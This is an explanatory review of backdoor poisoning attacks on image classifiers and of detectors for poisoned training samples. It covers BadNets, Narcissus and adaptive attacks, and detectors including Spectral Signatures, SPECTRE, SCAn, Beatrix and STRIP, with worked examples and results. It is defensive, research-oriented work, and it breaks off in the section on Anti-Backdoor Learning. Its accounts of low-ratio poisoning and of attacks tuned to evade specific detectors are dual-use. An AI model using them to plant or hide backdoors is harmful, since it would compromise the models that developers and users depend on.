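# Detecting backdoor-poisoned training data in supervised, self-supervised and transfer learning

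## Poisoned training data and three ways of training on them

In a backdoor attack by data poisoning, an attacker alters a small number of a machine-learning model's training samples so that the trained model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer the attacker chose whenever an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. The altered samples are called poisoned samples, and their share of the training set is the poison ratio. Detecting poisoned training data means searching for these samples before or during training so that whoever trains the model can delete them.

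Most of the research concerns image classifiers, and for years researchers assumed that these were trained from random weights on labelled images. Many models now learn first from unlabelled data or start from weights that someone else has trained. Both changes affect what an attacker can tamper with and what a defender can inspect.

### A sticker on a stop sign

The standard example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). They took 8,612 images of U.S. traffic signs in three classes (stop, speed limit and warning) and made copies of stop signs with a yellow square on them, about the size of a Post-it note. They labelled the copies as speed-limit signs and trained a sign detector on the mixture. The network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. This figure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test inputs containing the trigger (here,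 the square) that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. Its clean accuracy, the average accuracy on signs without the square, was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the mislabelled copies. Gu and his co-authors also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

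Ordinary testing would not have exposed the backdoor. Accuracy on held-out photographs drops by less than one percentage point, because those photographs contain no yellow squares. In a related version of the attack, however, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that fired only when the trigger was present. Many detectors search for traces of this kind.

In that experiment the attacker trained the network, and so could tamper with much more than the data. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes a far weaker attacker, who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training set and can only add a few samples. Adding around 50 poisoned samples to about 600,000 face images, a poison ratio below 0.01%, was enough for an attack success rate above 90%. The paper also showed that a physical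 object, such as ordinary reading glasses worn in front of the camera, could serve as the trigger.

Training-data detection is meant to stop this weaker attacker. *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a market in which companies gather data from many paid contributors and sell it to model developers. Any contributor may be malicious.

### Wrong labels and right labels

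In a dirty-label attack, the attacker alters a sample and changes its label to the target class, for example by adding a sticker to a picture of a stop sign and labeling it a speed-limit sign. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) explains that the model learns the trigger easily because nothing else in the picture suggests a speed-limit sign, so the trigger is the only feature that predicts the label. The attack's weakness is that anyone who looks through the data can see that the stop sign is mislabeled.

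In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only samples that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged, so a human inspector finds nothing mislabelled. Simply adding a trigger, such as a yellow square on a speed-limit sign, hardly works, because the sign's own features already account for the label and training puts little weight on the square. Zeng and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and found that it required poisoning about 70% of the target class. Practical clean-label attacks therefore make further changes to the image.

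Seven attacks recur in tests of detectors. Four of them are dirty-label:

- BadNets, the attack of Gu and colleagues, stamps a fixed, visible patch on the image.
- Blended, from Chen and colleagues, lays a faint second picture over the whole of it.
- WaNet, which Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, introduced, adds nothing to the image and instead bends it slightly with a smooth warp.
- ISSBA, from *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020), encodes a text string into each image as invisible noise, so that the trigger differs from one image to the next.

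The other three are clean-label:

- Label Consistent makes a target-class image harder to recognise by its own features and then adds an arbitrary trigger.
- Sleeper Agent perturbs target-class images so that their effect on the model's weights during training resembles that of triggered images from another class. The trigger itself never appears in the training data. (Hidden Trigger, a relative that its inventors tested on fine-tuning, works by matching features instead.)
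- Narcissus optimises the trigger until the trigger is itself strong evidence for the target class, and its attacker needs samples from that class only.

*ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) has the widest comparison of detectors on these attacks, covering 56 combinations of attack and training method. Newer detectors have appeared in the three years since, but later studies still draw on its choice of attacks. The table gives the amounts of poison *ASSET* used on CIFAR-10 and the success of each attack on unfiltered data.

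| Attack | Label | Poison ratio | Poisoned images | ASR without a defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | dirty | 5% | 2,500 | 96.5% |
| Blended | dirty | 5% | 2,500 | 94.9% |
| WaNet | dirty | 10% | 5,000 | 99.4% |
| ISSBA | dirty | 1% | 500 | 92.6% |
| Label Consistent | clean | 1% | 500 | 100% |
| Sleeper Agent | clean | 1% | 500 | 76.7% |
| Narcissus | clean | 0.05% | 25 | 99.7% |

Some of these amounts are larger than an attacker needs. Gao and colleagues poisoned only 1% of the same dataset with BadNets and with Blended and reached success rates above 99%. WaNet did not achieve a high success rate at 1%, so they raised its poisoning rate to 5%. An attacker has good reason to poison few samples, since they take less effort to poison and attract less notice.

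A poison ratio can also be measured against either the whole training set or the target class alone, which gives the in-class poison ratio. The 25 Narcissus images are 0.05% of the training set but 0.5% of the 5,000-image target class. The gap is of a similar size in a dirty-label attack, because the relabelled images all end up in one class. If an attacker takes 2,500 images from the other nine classes and relabels them as the target class, they make up 5% of the dataset and a third of the 7,500 images that now carry the target label. For a detector that examines one class at a time, the relevant figure is the larger, in-class ratio.

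Gao and colleagues distinguish the kind of trigger from the kind of backdoor, two things the literature often conflates. A universal backdoor activates on any input that carries the trigger, while a partial backdoor activates only if the input also belongs to a source class that the attacker chose. A partial version of the traffic-sign attack would make the model classify stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs but would not affect how it classifies stickered warning signs. Either kind of backdoor can use any of the usual triggers, so testing a detector against seven triggers gives little evidence that it can detect partial backdoors if all seven tests used universal ones.

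### Training from scratch on labelled data

In end-to-end supervised learning, the classical case, the developer has a set of images x, each paired with a label y, and a network f whose weights θ start out random. Training adjusts θ to minimize the total loss, the sum of L(f(x; θ), y) over all pairs, where L measures how far the network's output is from the label. Poisoned pairs are included in this sum in the same way as clean ones, so minimizing it also trains the backdoor into the weights.

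The attacker can insert poisoned samples into the labelled training set and has no other access. Pan and colleagues assume the attacker can poison at most half of it. The defender has the entire poisoned dataset, including the labels, and knows the training algorithm, so he can train a model on the suspect data and study how the model responds to each sample. He does not know the trigger or the target class, and he may not know whether any samples are poisoned. Many methods also require a base set, a small collection of samples the defender trusts to be clean.

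### Learning from unlabelled data first

Self-supervised learning uses labels only after it has trained an encoder, a network that turns an image into an embedding (a vector of features). It trains the encoder on a task made from the images themselves.

One family of such tasks is contrastive learning, which makes two random variants of each image, for instance by cropping it in two places, and trains the encoder to bring their embeddings closer together. Most versions, including SimCLR and MoCo, also push the embeddings of different images apart. BYOL is a closely related method that only pulls the embeddings of the two variants together. A masked autoencoder instead hides some of the pixels and trains the encoder, together with a second network called a decoder, to restore them.

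After either kind of pretraining, the developer adds a linear classifier, a single layer that maps embeddings to classes, and trains only that layer on labelled images. The labelled set can be small. *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Saha, Tejankar and colleagues, 2021) followed the usual practice of using 1% or 10% of the available labels.

In their threat model, the attacker publishes altered images on the web and hopes that somebody's data-collection script will pick them up. He has no control over training and needs no information about the network. The labelled images that later train the classifier are clean. Unlabelled data has no labels to falsify, so attacks on it put the trigger on images of the target class and rely on the trigger and the class occurring together. In the main experiment, Saha and colleagues altered half the images in one of a hundred categories, about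 650 images, which gave an in-class poison ratio of 50% and a poison ratio of 0.5% across the whole dataset.

The defender must find those images in the unlabelled set. Pan and colleagues assume that he can see both the unlabelled data and the labelled data for the final layer, and that he knows both training algorithms. This assumption is generous, since whoever trains an encoder for general use may not know what others will build on it. Pan and colleagues also examined a stricter case in which the defender does not know how many classes the later task has. In either case he has no labels for the suspect images, so he cannot sort them into classes and look for an odd group within one, or check whether an image matches its label. Inspecting the images by hand is hardly practical either, because, as Saha and colleagues point out, it would cost about as much as annotating the whole collection,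 an expense self-supervised learning is meant to avoid.

### Fine-tuning a pretrained model

Transfer learning minimises the same kind of loss on labelled data as supervised learning, but starts from the weights of a pretrained model. In full fine-tuning, the developer updates all the weights. In last-layer fine-tuning, the developer updates only the final layer, so the embeddings remain the same as in the pretrained model.

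In transfer learning, the attacker poisons the labelled fine-tuning set. The defender sees that whole set and knows both the pretrained model and the fine-tuning algorithm. Pan and colleagues note that the set is often too small to train a model from scratch, so the defender cannot always use a detector that relies on supervised training from scratch.

The phrase "backdoor in transfer learning" also has an older meaning, in which the backdoor is in the pretrained model. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, a user downloads a backdoored network for U.S. traffic signs and retrains its final layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The backdoor survived the retraining, and the new network's accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish signs but 61.6% on signs with the trigger. Even a perfect detector of poisoned samples would have flagged nothing, because every image in the user's fine-tuning set was clean.

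### Samples, models and inputs

A defender can look for a backdoor in the training data, the trained model, or the inputs it receives once deployed. Each task requires different access, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

Detection of backdoored models tests whether a network contains a backdoor. Neural Cleanse, an early method, reconstructs for each class a small patch that pushes images into that class, and flags the model if one class needs an abnormally small patch. It does not identify the training images responsible. Filtering at test time checks whether an individual input carries a trigger. STRIP, for example, perturbs the input and tests whether the prediction stays suspiciously constant. Neither task requires the training data, so both suit someone who has bought or downloaded a finished model.

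The data company that Gao and colleagues describe is in the opposite position. It has the data but never sees the models its customers will train, which will have many different designs. Checking each model would be impractical, whereas cleaning the dataset once protects every customer. Developers who train their own models can also clean the dataset. Alternatively, they can use a training procedure that resists poison without identifying it, but this takes more computation and sometimes lowers accuracy, even when the dataset is clean.

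Nguyen and Tran report that the WaNet attack escapes the defences they tried, but in their threat model the attacker controls training and delivers a finished network. During training, the attacker adds images with random warps and correct labels, so that the network learns one specific warp instead of the pixel-level traces that warping leaves. Nguyen and Tran exclude defences that inspect training data, which they consider inapplicable when the attacker does the training. Their result therefore does not show whether a defender who has the poisoned images could find them.

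Some techniques can be used in more than one of these categories. Pan and colleagues, for example, ran STRIP on training images instead of incoming ones to test how well it detects poisoned samples.

### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

A detector marks each training sample as poisoned or clean, and two rates measure its performance. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of poisoned samples it flags, TP / (TP + FN), where TP is the number of poisoned samples flagged and FN is the number missed. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean samples it wrongly flags, FP / (FP + TN), where FP is the number of clean samples flagged and TN is the number not flagged. Names vary between papers, and Gao and colleagues call the true positive rate "detection accuracy".

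A defence can fail even when these rates look good, because a few missed samples can be enough to plant the backdoor. A further test is to delete the flagged samples, train a model on the rest, and measure its attack success rate and clean accuracy. In 2023 tests by Pan and colleagues, one detector caught 98.1% of the Blended samples, but the model trained on the remaining data still had an attack success rate of 31.3%. They found that as few as 30 leftover poisoned images could keep the rate above 30%. If a dataset has 2,500 poisoned images, a detector has to catch about 98.8% of them to leave only 30.

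Rare poison raises a different difficulty, because even a detector with a low false positive rate can flag more clean images than poisoned ones. In the Narcissus attack on CIFAR-10, 25 of the 50,000 images were poisoned, a ratio of 0.05%. ASSET, the detector that Pan and colleagues proposed, had a true positive rate of 92% and a false positive rate of 0.34% on this attack, so it caught 23 poisoned images but also flagged about 170 clean ones. About one in eight of the flagged images was poisoned.

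The general rule, with p for the poison ratio, is

share of flagged samples that are poisoned = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR).

When p is tiny, the second term in the denominator dominates even if the false positive rate looks negligible. On BadNets at a poison ratio of 5%, the same detector had a somewhat higher false positive rate, 0.55%, but about nine in ten of the images it flagged were poisoned, because there were a hundred times as many poisoned images to find.

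The list was good enough for cleaning the dataset, even though seven-eighths of the images on it were wrongly flagged. Deleting the flagged images cut the attack success rate from 99.7% to 9.68%, roughly what guessing among ten classes would give, and clean accuracy stayed at 94.9%. The list would be a poor guide for tracing the attacker, since most of the people who contributed the flagged images would have done nothing wrong.

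Newer detectors still have this problem. Gao and colleagues report that Telltale, their 2025 detector, had a true positive rate of at least 95.52% and a false positive rate of at most 0.61% in all their experiments, including those with Narcissus. At those limits, a detector would catch 24 of the 25 poisoned images and flag about 305 clean ones, so about one in fourteen flagged images would be poisoned. Because only one more poisoned image remains to be caught, the list can become much cleaner only if the false positive rate falls.

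## Detectors that search the features of a trained model

Some of the earliest training-data detectors look for traces of a backdoor after a model has learned it. The defender trains an ordinary classifier on the suspect dataset, runs every training image through it, and records each image's embedding, usually the output of the last hidden layer or one near it. The defender then groups the embeddings by label and checks each class for clusters. If a class contains two clusters where the others contain one, the defender deletes the images in the suspicious cluster and trains a new model on the rest.

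These detectors need a trained model because poisoned images hardly stand out as pixels. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, ran their detector directly on the images and found the signal too weak. Training amplifies the signal because the trigger predicts the label so well. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, measured how far the trigger can dominate the rest of an image. They trained models on a poisoned set of German traffic signs, then pasted the trigger onto random images that belonged to no class. The models assigned at least 98.7% of these images to the target class.

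The procedure assumes that, in the embeddings of a model trained on poisoned data, the poisoned and clean samples of the target class form separate clusters, while each other class forms only one. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) call this assumption latent separability in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. They plotted the embeddings for six published attacks on CIFAR-10 and saw the separation every time. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that detecting backdoored samples is an ill-defined task without some assumption. The five detectors below differ mainly in what they expect the poisoned group to look like and in what the defender must know beforehand.

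### Splitting each class in two

The most direct method is Activation Clustering, which Chen, Carvalho and colleagues describe in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018). They argue that a backdoored network gives a stickered stop sign and a real speed-limit sign the same label based on different features, and that the last hidden layer should reflect this difference.

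For each class, the method reduces that layer's activations to a few dimensions with independent component analysis, because distances between points become uninformative in high dimensions. It then runs k-means clustering with k = 2, which places two centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats these last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

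K-means returns two clusters whether or not the class contains poison, so the defender has to decide whether either is suspicious. One way is to compare their sizes. In Chen, Carvalho and colleagues' experiments, a clean class split roughly in half, whereas a class with 10% poison should split about 10 to 90. The defender can also compute a silhouette score, which is high when clusters are compact and far apart, and treat a high score as evidence of two real groups. The check that takes the most computation is to train another model without the suspicious cluster and use it to classify the removed images. If it assigns more of them to some other class than to the class they are labeled as, they are probably poisoned images that the attacker took from that other class.

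None of this requires trusted clean images, which was the method's main advantage in 2018. The size comparison requires an upper limit on the proportion of poison in a class, and the silhouette check assumes that poison makes up less than half of the class. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, and found that k-means separated poisoned from legitimate data over 99% of the time. If the poison is rare or close to the clean samples, though, the best split of a class into two clusters may be unrelated to the attack.

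### Projecting on the direction of greatest spread

Spectral Signatures, the method of Tran and colleagues, gives every sample a score instead of assigning it to a cluster. For one class with embeddings h₁, …, hₙ and mean h̄, it subtracts the mean from each embedding and stacks the results as the rows of a matrix. The top right singular vector v of that matrix is the direction in which the embeddings vary most. The score of sample i is

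τᵢ = ((hᵢ − h̄) · v)²,

the squared distance from the mean along that direction. A group of poisoned samples lying far from the rest stretches the class towards itself, so v should point roughly at the group and its members should get the highest scores.

Take a class with six clean samples and two poisoned ones, whose embeddings have only two dimensions. Their mean is (3, 3).

| Sample | Embedding | Minus the mean | Score |
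|---|---|---|---|
| clean | (1, 2) | (−2, −1) | 1 |
| clean | (5, 2) | (2, −1) | 1 |
| clean | (2, 2) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| clean | (4, 2) | (1, −1) | 1 |
| clean | (3, 2) | (0, −1) | 1 |
| clean | (3, 0) | (0, −3) | 9 |
| poisoned | (2, 7) | (−1, 4) | 16 |
| poisoned | (4, 7) | (1, 4) | 16 |

The squared deviations sum to 12 horizontally and 46 vertically, and the products of the two coordinates sum to 0, so v is the vertical direction (0, 1). Each score is therefore the squared vertical deviation.

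If the defender thinks a class contains at most ε poisoned samples, he removes the 1.5 × ε samples with the highest scores. With ε = 2 he removes three, which in this example are both poisoned samples and the clean one at (3, 0).

The defender does not know the target class, so he removes the same number of samples from every class. On CIFAR-10, if at most 250 images are poisoned, he deletes 375 from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in all, of which at least 3,500 are clean. Pan and colleagues object that defenders can rarely estimate the poison ratio accurately, and that the scores of clean and poisoned samples often overlap, so a poor estimate badly hurts detection.

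Tran and colleagues also prove a condition under which the score works. Suppose the clean and poisoned embeddings each have variance at most σ² in every direction, and let ε now be the fraction of the class that is poisoned, not the count. If the squared distance between the two groups' means is at least 6σ²/ε, some threshold on the score separates the groups with less than a fraction ε of each on the wrong side. The condition requires the means to be about 11σ apart at 5% poison and about 24σ apart at 1%. It is sufficient but not necessary, though it shows why a smaller group is harder to find.

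In the main CIFAR-10 results, with 250 or 500 poisoned images in the target class, the method usually missed few or none of them. It did worst on a set of 250 aeroplane images with a one-pixel trigger and the label "bird", missing 57. Retraining on the remaining data still cut the attack success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%, because a model needs many examples to learn such a small trigger.

A clean class may also contain two groups, which could mislead the detector. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single class of pets and poisoned either that class or the automobile class. At most six poisoned images remained after filtering in any run. The poisoned images were still further from the cats and dogs than the cats and dogs were from each other.

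### Rescaling by the spread of the clean samples

The direction of greatest spread may be unrelated to the poison. If each clean sample in the example above were three times as far from the mean horizontally, and the poisoned samples stayed where they are, the squared deviations would add up to 92 horizontally and still 46 vertically, so v would be horizontal. The clean samples would score 36, 36, 9, 9, 0 and 0, and the poisoned ones 1 each. A defender who deleted the three highest-scoring samples would delete only clean ones.

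Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) observed this on real data in *SPECTRE*. When a CIFAR-10 class contained 5,000 clean images and 125 images poisoned with a one-pixel trigger, Spectral Signatures removed clean images and left the poisoned ones in place. As a result, the attack success rate rose from 62.7% without a defence to 83.4% with Spectral Signatures.

SPECTRE remedies this by measuring distances in units of the clean samples' spread, an operation called whitening. In the stretched example, the clean samples have a standard deviation of about 3.9 horizontally and 0.75 vertically. The poisoned samples lie 7.2 standard deviations from the clean mean on the vertical axis, and no clean sample is more than 2.3 from it on either axis.

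The calculation above uses the labels "clean" and "poisoned", which the defender doesn't have. The defender can't use the covariance of all the samples instead, because the poison inflates the spread in the direction the defender needs to find. Whitening all eight points with their joint covariance would make the horizontal and vertical spread equal, leaving no top direction. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator, an algorithm that approximates the mean and covariance of the clean majority even when an unknown minority of the samples is corrupt.

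The method proceeds as follows:

1. Project the embeddings of a class onto their top k singular directions. CIFAR-10 embeddings in these experiments had 4,096 dimensions and each class had only about 5,000 samples, far too few to estimate a full covariance matrix robustly.
2. Estimate the clean mean and covariance, and whiten all the samples with them.
3. Score each whitened sample z by zᵀQz / tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(C − I) / (‖C‖ − 1)), C is the covariance of the whitened samples, ‖C‖ is its largest eigenvalue and I is the identity matrix.
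4. Delete the highest-scoring samples, 1.5 times the assumed amount of poison.

The quantum entropy score, the formula in step 3, is a compromise between two simpler scores. At α = 0 it is the squared length of z divided by k, which weights all directions equally. As α grows, it approaches the squared projection on the top direction, as in Spectral Signatures. Neither extreme is reliable. When 500 poisoned images carried a one-pixel trigger, squared length left 3 of them in the data and the projection left 118. When 62 poisoned images each carried one of three different pixels, squared length left 22 and the projection left 5. With α = 4, the value Hayase and colleagues used throughout, 0 poisoned images remained in the first test and 5 in the second.

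No fixed k suits every attack, so SPECTRE tries many values. After each trial removal, it whitens all the samples, including the removed ones, with the covariance of those that are left, and it keeps the k with the highest average score. If the removal caught the poison, the removed samples lie far from the cleaned data and raise that average. Running the same search on every class also identifies the target class. SPECTRE then deletes samples only from that class, so it discards far fewer clean images than Spectral Signatures. It requires no clean data, but it needs an assumed poison fraction, and the guarantee behind its robust estimator assumes that clean embeddings are Gaussian.

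Hayase and colleagues tested how much the robust estimate contributes by removing parts of the method. In one test, the attacker divided 250 poisoned images into three groups, gave each group a different one-pixel trigger, and used all three pixels together at test time. Without whitening, the method found none of the poisoned images. It found 119 when it whitened with the ordinary covariance, and the full method found 245.

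### Comparing classes with one another

The detectors described so far examine each class separately, at least until they choose a target. Tang and colleagues argued that this discards useful evidence, and they devised an attack called TaCT to prove it. TaCT plants a partial backdoor. Besides mislabelled images from the source class, the attacker adds "cover" images from other classes that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. The model then has to combine the trigger with features of the source class, and in a two-dimensional projection the poisoned embeddings overlap with the clean ones.

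Tang and colleagues set Activation Clustering's threshold to catch 95% of infected classes in the German traffic sign data. At that threshold, it flagged no clean classes as infected against ordinary backdoors, but it flagged 77.5% of them against TaCT.

The SCAn detector models each embedding as r = μ + e. The identity vector μ is the same for every member of a class, and the variation e covers factors such as lighting, pose or expression. The crucial assumption is that e has the same distribution in every class. People smile in much the same way, for example, so what a defender learns about variation from one person's photographs should apply to another's.

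SCAn first estimates the covariance S of the variation from a small set of trusted clean images. In each class of the suspect data it then fits two explanations. One has a single identity vector μ. The other has two, μ₁ and μ₂, with the same covariance S around both. To fit the second, SCAn assigns samples to two groups at random, estimates the two vectors, finds the boundary that best separates the groups, reassigns the samples accordingly and repeats until nothing changes. The evidence for two groups is

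J = Σ [(r − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ) − (r − μⱼ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μⱼ)],

where the sum runs over all samples in the class and μⱼ is the identity vector of the group containing r. J measures how much closer the samples lie to their own group's centre than to one common centre. Two centres always fit at least a little better than one, so SCAn reports a class only if its J is extreme compared with those of the other classes.

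In the same traffic-sign test, SCAn wrongly reported 0.15% of clean classes. SCAn needs some clean data. Tang and colleagues began with 10% of the dataset, but found that 0.3% was enough for TaCT and that up to 17% of the "clean" images could be poisoned. Comparison across classes fails if too many classes are infected. With clean data equal to 1% of the training set, SCAn started to miss target classes when the attacker used eight or more triggers aimed at different classes.

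Tang and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector. An optimisation procedure adjusted the TaCT trigger 10,000 times, retraining the model and rerunning SCAn each time. After a month of computation, it had made no meaningful progress.

### Looking beyond averages

SCAn can tell two groups apart only if their means differ. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* that this makes it inadequate against dynamic backdoors, in which each image gets its own trigger that works on no other image. They also found that about 60% of the features they examined were not normally distributed, although SCAn and SPECTRE both assume that features are.

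The Beatrix detector measures how features occur together. A layer of a convolutional network produces many channels, each a small map of where some feature appears in the image. If these maps are written as the rows of a matrix V, the Gram matrix VVᵀ contains, for each pair of channels, the product of their activations summed over all positions. For example, if two channels each have activation 1 at a single position and 0 elsewhere, their entry in the Gram matrix is 1 if the positions match and 0 if they differ. Each channel's average activation is the same in both cases, so a method that compares only averages cannot distinguish them.

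Beatrix also computes higher-order versions by raising every activation to the power p before multiplying and taking the p-th root of the result. This gives more weight to strong activations. Ma and colleagues started with orders up to nine and found that four were enough.

Beatrix uses simple statistics because the defender has few clean images to estimate them from. For each entry of the Gram matrices, it finds the median over the clean images of a class and the median absolute deviation, the typical distance from that median. Values within ten of these deviations of the median count as normal. An image's score is the distance by which its entries fall outside these limits, averaged over all entries. The defender sets the threshold from the clean images' scores, for example at the level that 95% of them stay below. A further test compares flagged and unflagged samples in each class to identify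 the target class, without assuming any shape for their distributions.

Ma and colleagues report that Beatrix achieved an F1 score, which combines precision with the true positive rate, of 91.1% on dynamic backdoors, compared with 36.9% for the best earlier defence. In the experiments the defender had 30 clean images per class, though eight were enough to identify the infected class. These results are only indirect evidence about cleaning a dataset, because they designed Beatrix to screen inputs to a finished model. The attack in their main tests also trains its trigger generator jointly with the classifier, which someone who only contributes data could not do.

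### Attacks that close the gap

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) gave the first signs that poisoned and clean embeddings need not separate. It tested Spectral Signatures against its own attack, which makes poisoned images resemble triggered ones in feature space. The attacker had poisoned 100 of the 800 images in one class. The defender knew which class it was and could flag 135 of its images, but for most pairs of classes found none of the poisoned ones. However, the experiment used a pretrained model and predated the stronger detectors.

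Qi and colleagues made a more general challenge, in which the attacker can only contribute data and the victim trains from scratch. They observe that a model trained on an ordinary poisoned dataset tends to learn a separate rule, "trigger means target class", that ignores the rest of the image. Their attacks add triggered images with correct labels, much like the cover images in TaCT but drawn from all classes. To fit these, the model has to weigh the trigger against the rest of the image, so the embeddings of poisoned samples mix features of both.

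This also weakens the backdoor. To compensate, the attacker puts faint, partial and varied versions of the trigger in the training images and uses the full-strength trigger only at test time. Varying the trigger also makes the marked images less likely to form a single cluster.

Qi and colleagues tested a version based on Blended and one based on patches. The table gives the share of poisoned samples each detector removed on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs, when 150 poisoned images carried the target label.

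| Detector | BadNets | Blended | TaCT | Adaptive blend | Adaptive patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | 100% | 0% | 33.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Spectral Signatures | 98.0% | 53.8% | 62.9% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| SCAn | 99.1% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 100% | 96.4% | 100% | 6.9% | 0% |

Activation Clustering and SCAn caught none of the adaptive blend's poison, but at this low amount of poison they also missed every sample of the ordinary Blended attack. Their failure is therefore weaker evidence for the adaptive attack's stealth than SPECTRE's, which removed at least 96% of the poison in each of the older attacks shown and almost none in the new ones. Models trained on the data SPECTRE had cleaned still had attack success rates of 69.0% for the adaptive blend and 94.8% for the adaptive patch.

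Using less poison was also not enough by itself to evade detection. SPECTRE caught 84% of the poisoned images in an ordinary Blended attack that used only 50, and 67.3% of those in the adaptive blend attack when Qi and colleagues left out the correctly labelled triggered images.

Tang and colleagues' failed month-long search now looks less reassuring, because the failure of an automated search is little evidence about attacks outside the space it covers. Theirs varied the trigger and kept the rest of TaCT fixed, whereas the new attacks also changed which classes the images came from and used a different trigger in training than afterwards.

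### What is left to detect

Without any defence, the adaptive blend succeeded on 76.5% of triggered test images, compared with 89.0% for ordinary Blended. Adding more correctly labelled triggered images to hide the attack better lowered its success rate to 56.5%. The attacks also became much easier to detect when the number of poisoned images with the target label rose to 1,000, because a pattern that common leaves a strong signal in the embeddings whatever else the attacker does.

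Qi and colleagues also acknowledge that the poisoned and clean embeddings never fully merge. When they used the true labels to compute the linear boundary that best separates the two groups, their distributions still differed. Attackers who control training can remove even this difference, but it was an open question whether attackers who only supply data can do so. The result therefore refutes the claim that poison always forms an obvious cluster, but a detector might still find the remaining difference without being given the labels.

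Density-based clustering is one candidate. It groups points that have many close neighbours and leaves isolated points unassigned, so it need not split every class in two as k-means does. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues tried one such algorithm, DBSCAN, in 2018 and preferred k-means for its speed and accuracy, but their test predates the adaptive attacks and doesn't show which method handles them better. Density-based methods may struggle with these attacks because they rely on a sparse region between groups, which the attacks fill in. The target classes of the adaptive attacks had silhouette scores of about 0.09 and 0.11, compared with 0.26 to 0.47 for the six older attacks.

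Beatrix might also detect Qi and colleagues' adaptive attacks, since it can in principle separate groups with the same average embedding, but it was not among the four detectors in their main comparison. Its success on dynamic triggers doesn't show that it would, because dynamic attacks vary the trigger but do not necessarily include triggered images with correct labels, as the adaptive attacks do. SPECTRE removed 99.8% of the poison when Qi and colleagues tried it on an existing dynamic attack, but almost none in their adaptive attacks.

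*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) re-examines an older score, Spectral Signatures, on models of program code. The method again computes a singular value decomposition for each label. Every attack configuration in the paper reached a 100% success rate, even at a poisoning rate of 1%.

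## Detectors that read a model's outputs and loss curves

Even if an attacker mixes the embeddings of poisoned and clean samples, the trained model must still assign triggered inputs to the target class. Some detectors therefore ignore the embeddings and use either the model's class probabilities or its loss on each sample. For one image, the usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the labelled class. The loss is 0.01 if p = 0.99, 0.69 if p = 0.5, and 2.3 if p = 0.1, the probability each class gets when a model guesses evenly among ten.

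A model's outputs and losses are easy to collect, but it is hard to decide which patterns in them indicate poison. Every kind of supervised training has a loss, even for tasks without classes.

### Overlaying a second image

In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) used the fact that a universal backdoor's trigger works on any image, which is also what makes the backdoor useful to an attacker. They trained a digit classifier on data in which 600 images had a small square in the corner and the label 7. When they blended other digits over a clean 8, the prediction changed with the overlay, but when they blended the same digits over an 8 with the square, the model predicted 7 every time.

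STRIP scores an image by making N copies, blending each with a different trusted image, and running the blends through the model. It computes the entropy −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ for each blend, where yᵢ is the probability the model assigns to class i, and averages the results. The entropy is 0 if the model puts all its probability on one class, 1 if it splits it evenly between two, and about 3.3 if it spreads it evenly over ten. A low average suggests that the image contains a trigger. The score measures how confident the model is about each blend, not whether it predicts the same class for all of them, although a strong trigger produces both high confidence and matching predictions.

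The defender sets the threshold by computing the score for some clean images, fitting a normal distribution to the results, and picking the value below which, say, 1% of clean images should fall. On CIFAR-10 with a small patch as the trigger, the lowest score among 2,000 clean images was 0.029 and the highest among 2,000 triggered ones was below 0.00000001, so a threshold between them made no errors. The gap was much smaller when the trigger was a Hello Kitty picture laid over the whole image at 70% transparency, with a lowest clean score of 0.0035 and a highest triggered score of 0.0024.

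STRIP relies on the trigger outweighing everything else in the image. A partial backdoor also needs features of the source class, which the overlay obscures. Gao, Xu and colleagues tested a trigger that worked on 98.2% of images from seven source classes but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. Clean and triggered images still had different score distributions, but a defender without triggered examples would not know where to set the threshold, and the team concluded that STRIP appears ineffective against such backdoors.

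An overlay can also hide the trigger. *MISA* (2021) shows blends of triggered and clean images in which backdoored models no longer detected the trigger. For some models trained on German traffic signs and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the scores of clean and triggered images overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them.

*STRIP* assumes that the defender never sees the poisoned training data. When Pan and colleagues ran the detector on the CIFAR-10 training set in 2023, it caught every Label Consistent image, but only 25.4% of the BadNets images and none of the 25 Narcissus images. On WaNet it flagged 5.1% of the poisoned images and 10.0% of the clean ones, which is worse than picking images at random. Gao and colleagues' 2025 paper on the Telltale detector, which has the same first author as *STRIP*, cites this comparison and tests Telltale only against newer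 methods.

### Samples whose loss falls first

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), a 2021 method, examines the loss of each training image early in training. A model should learn a trigger such as a yellow square sooner than it learns what a bird looks like, so the loss of the poisoned images should fall first.

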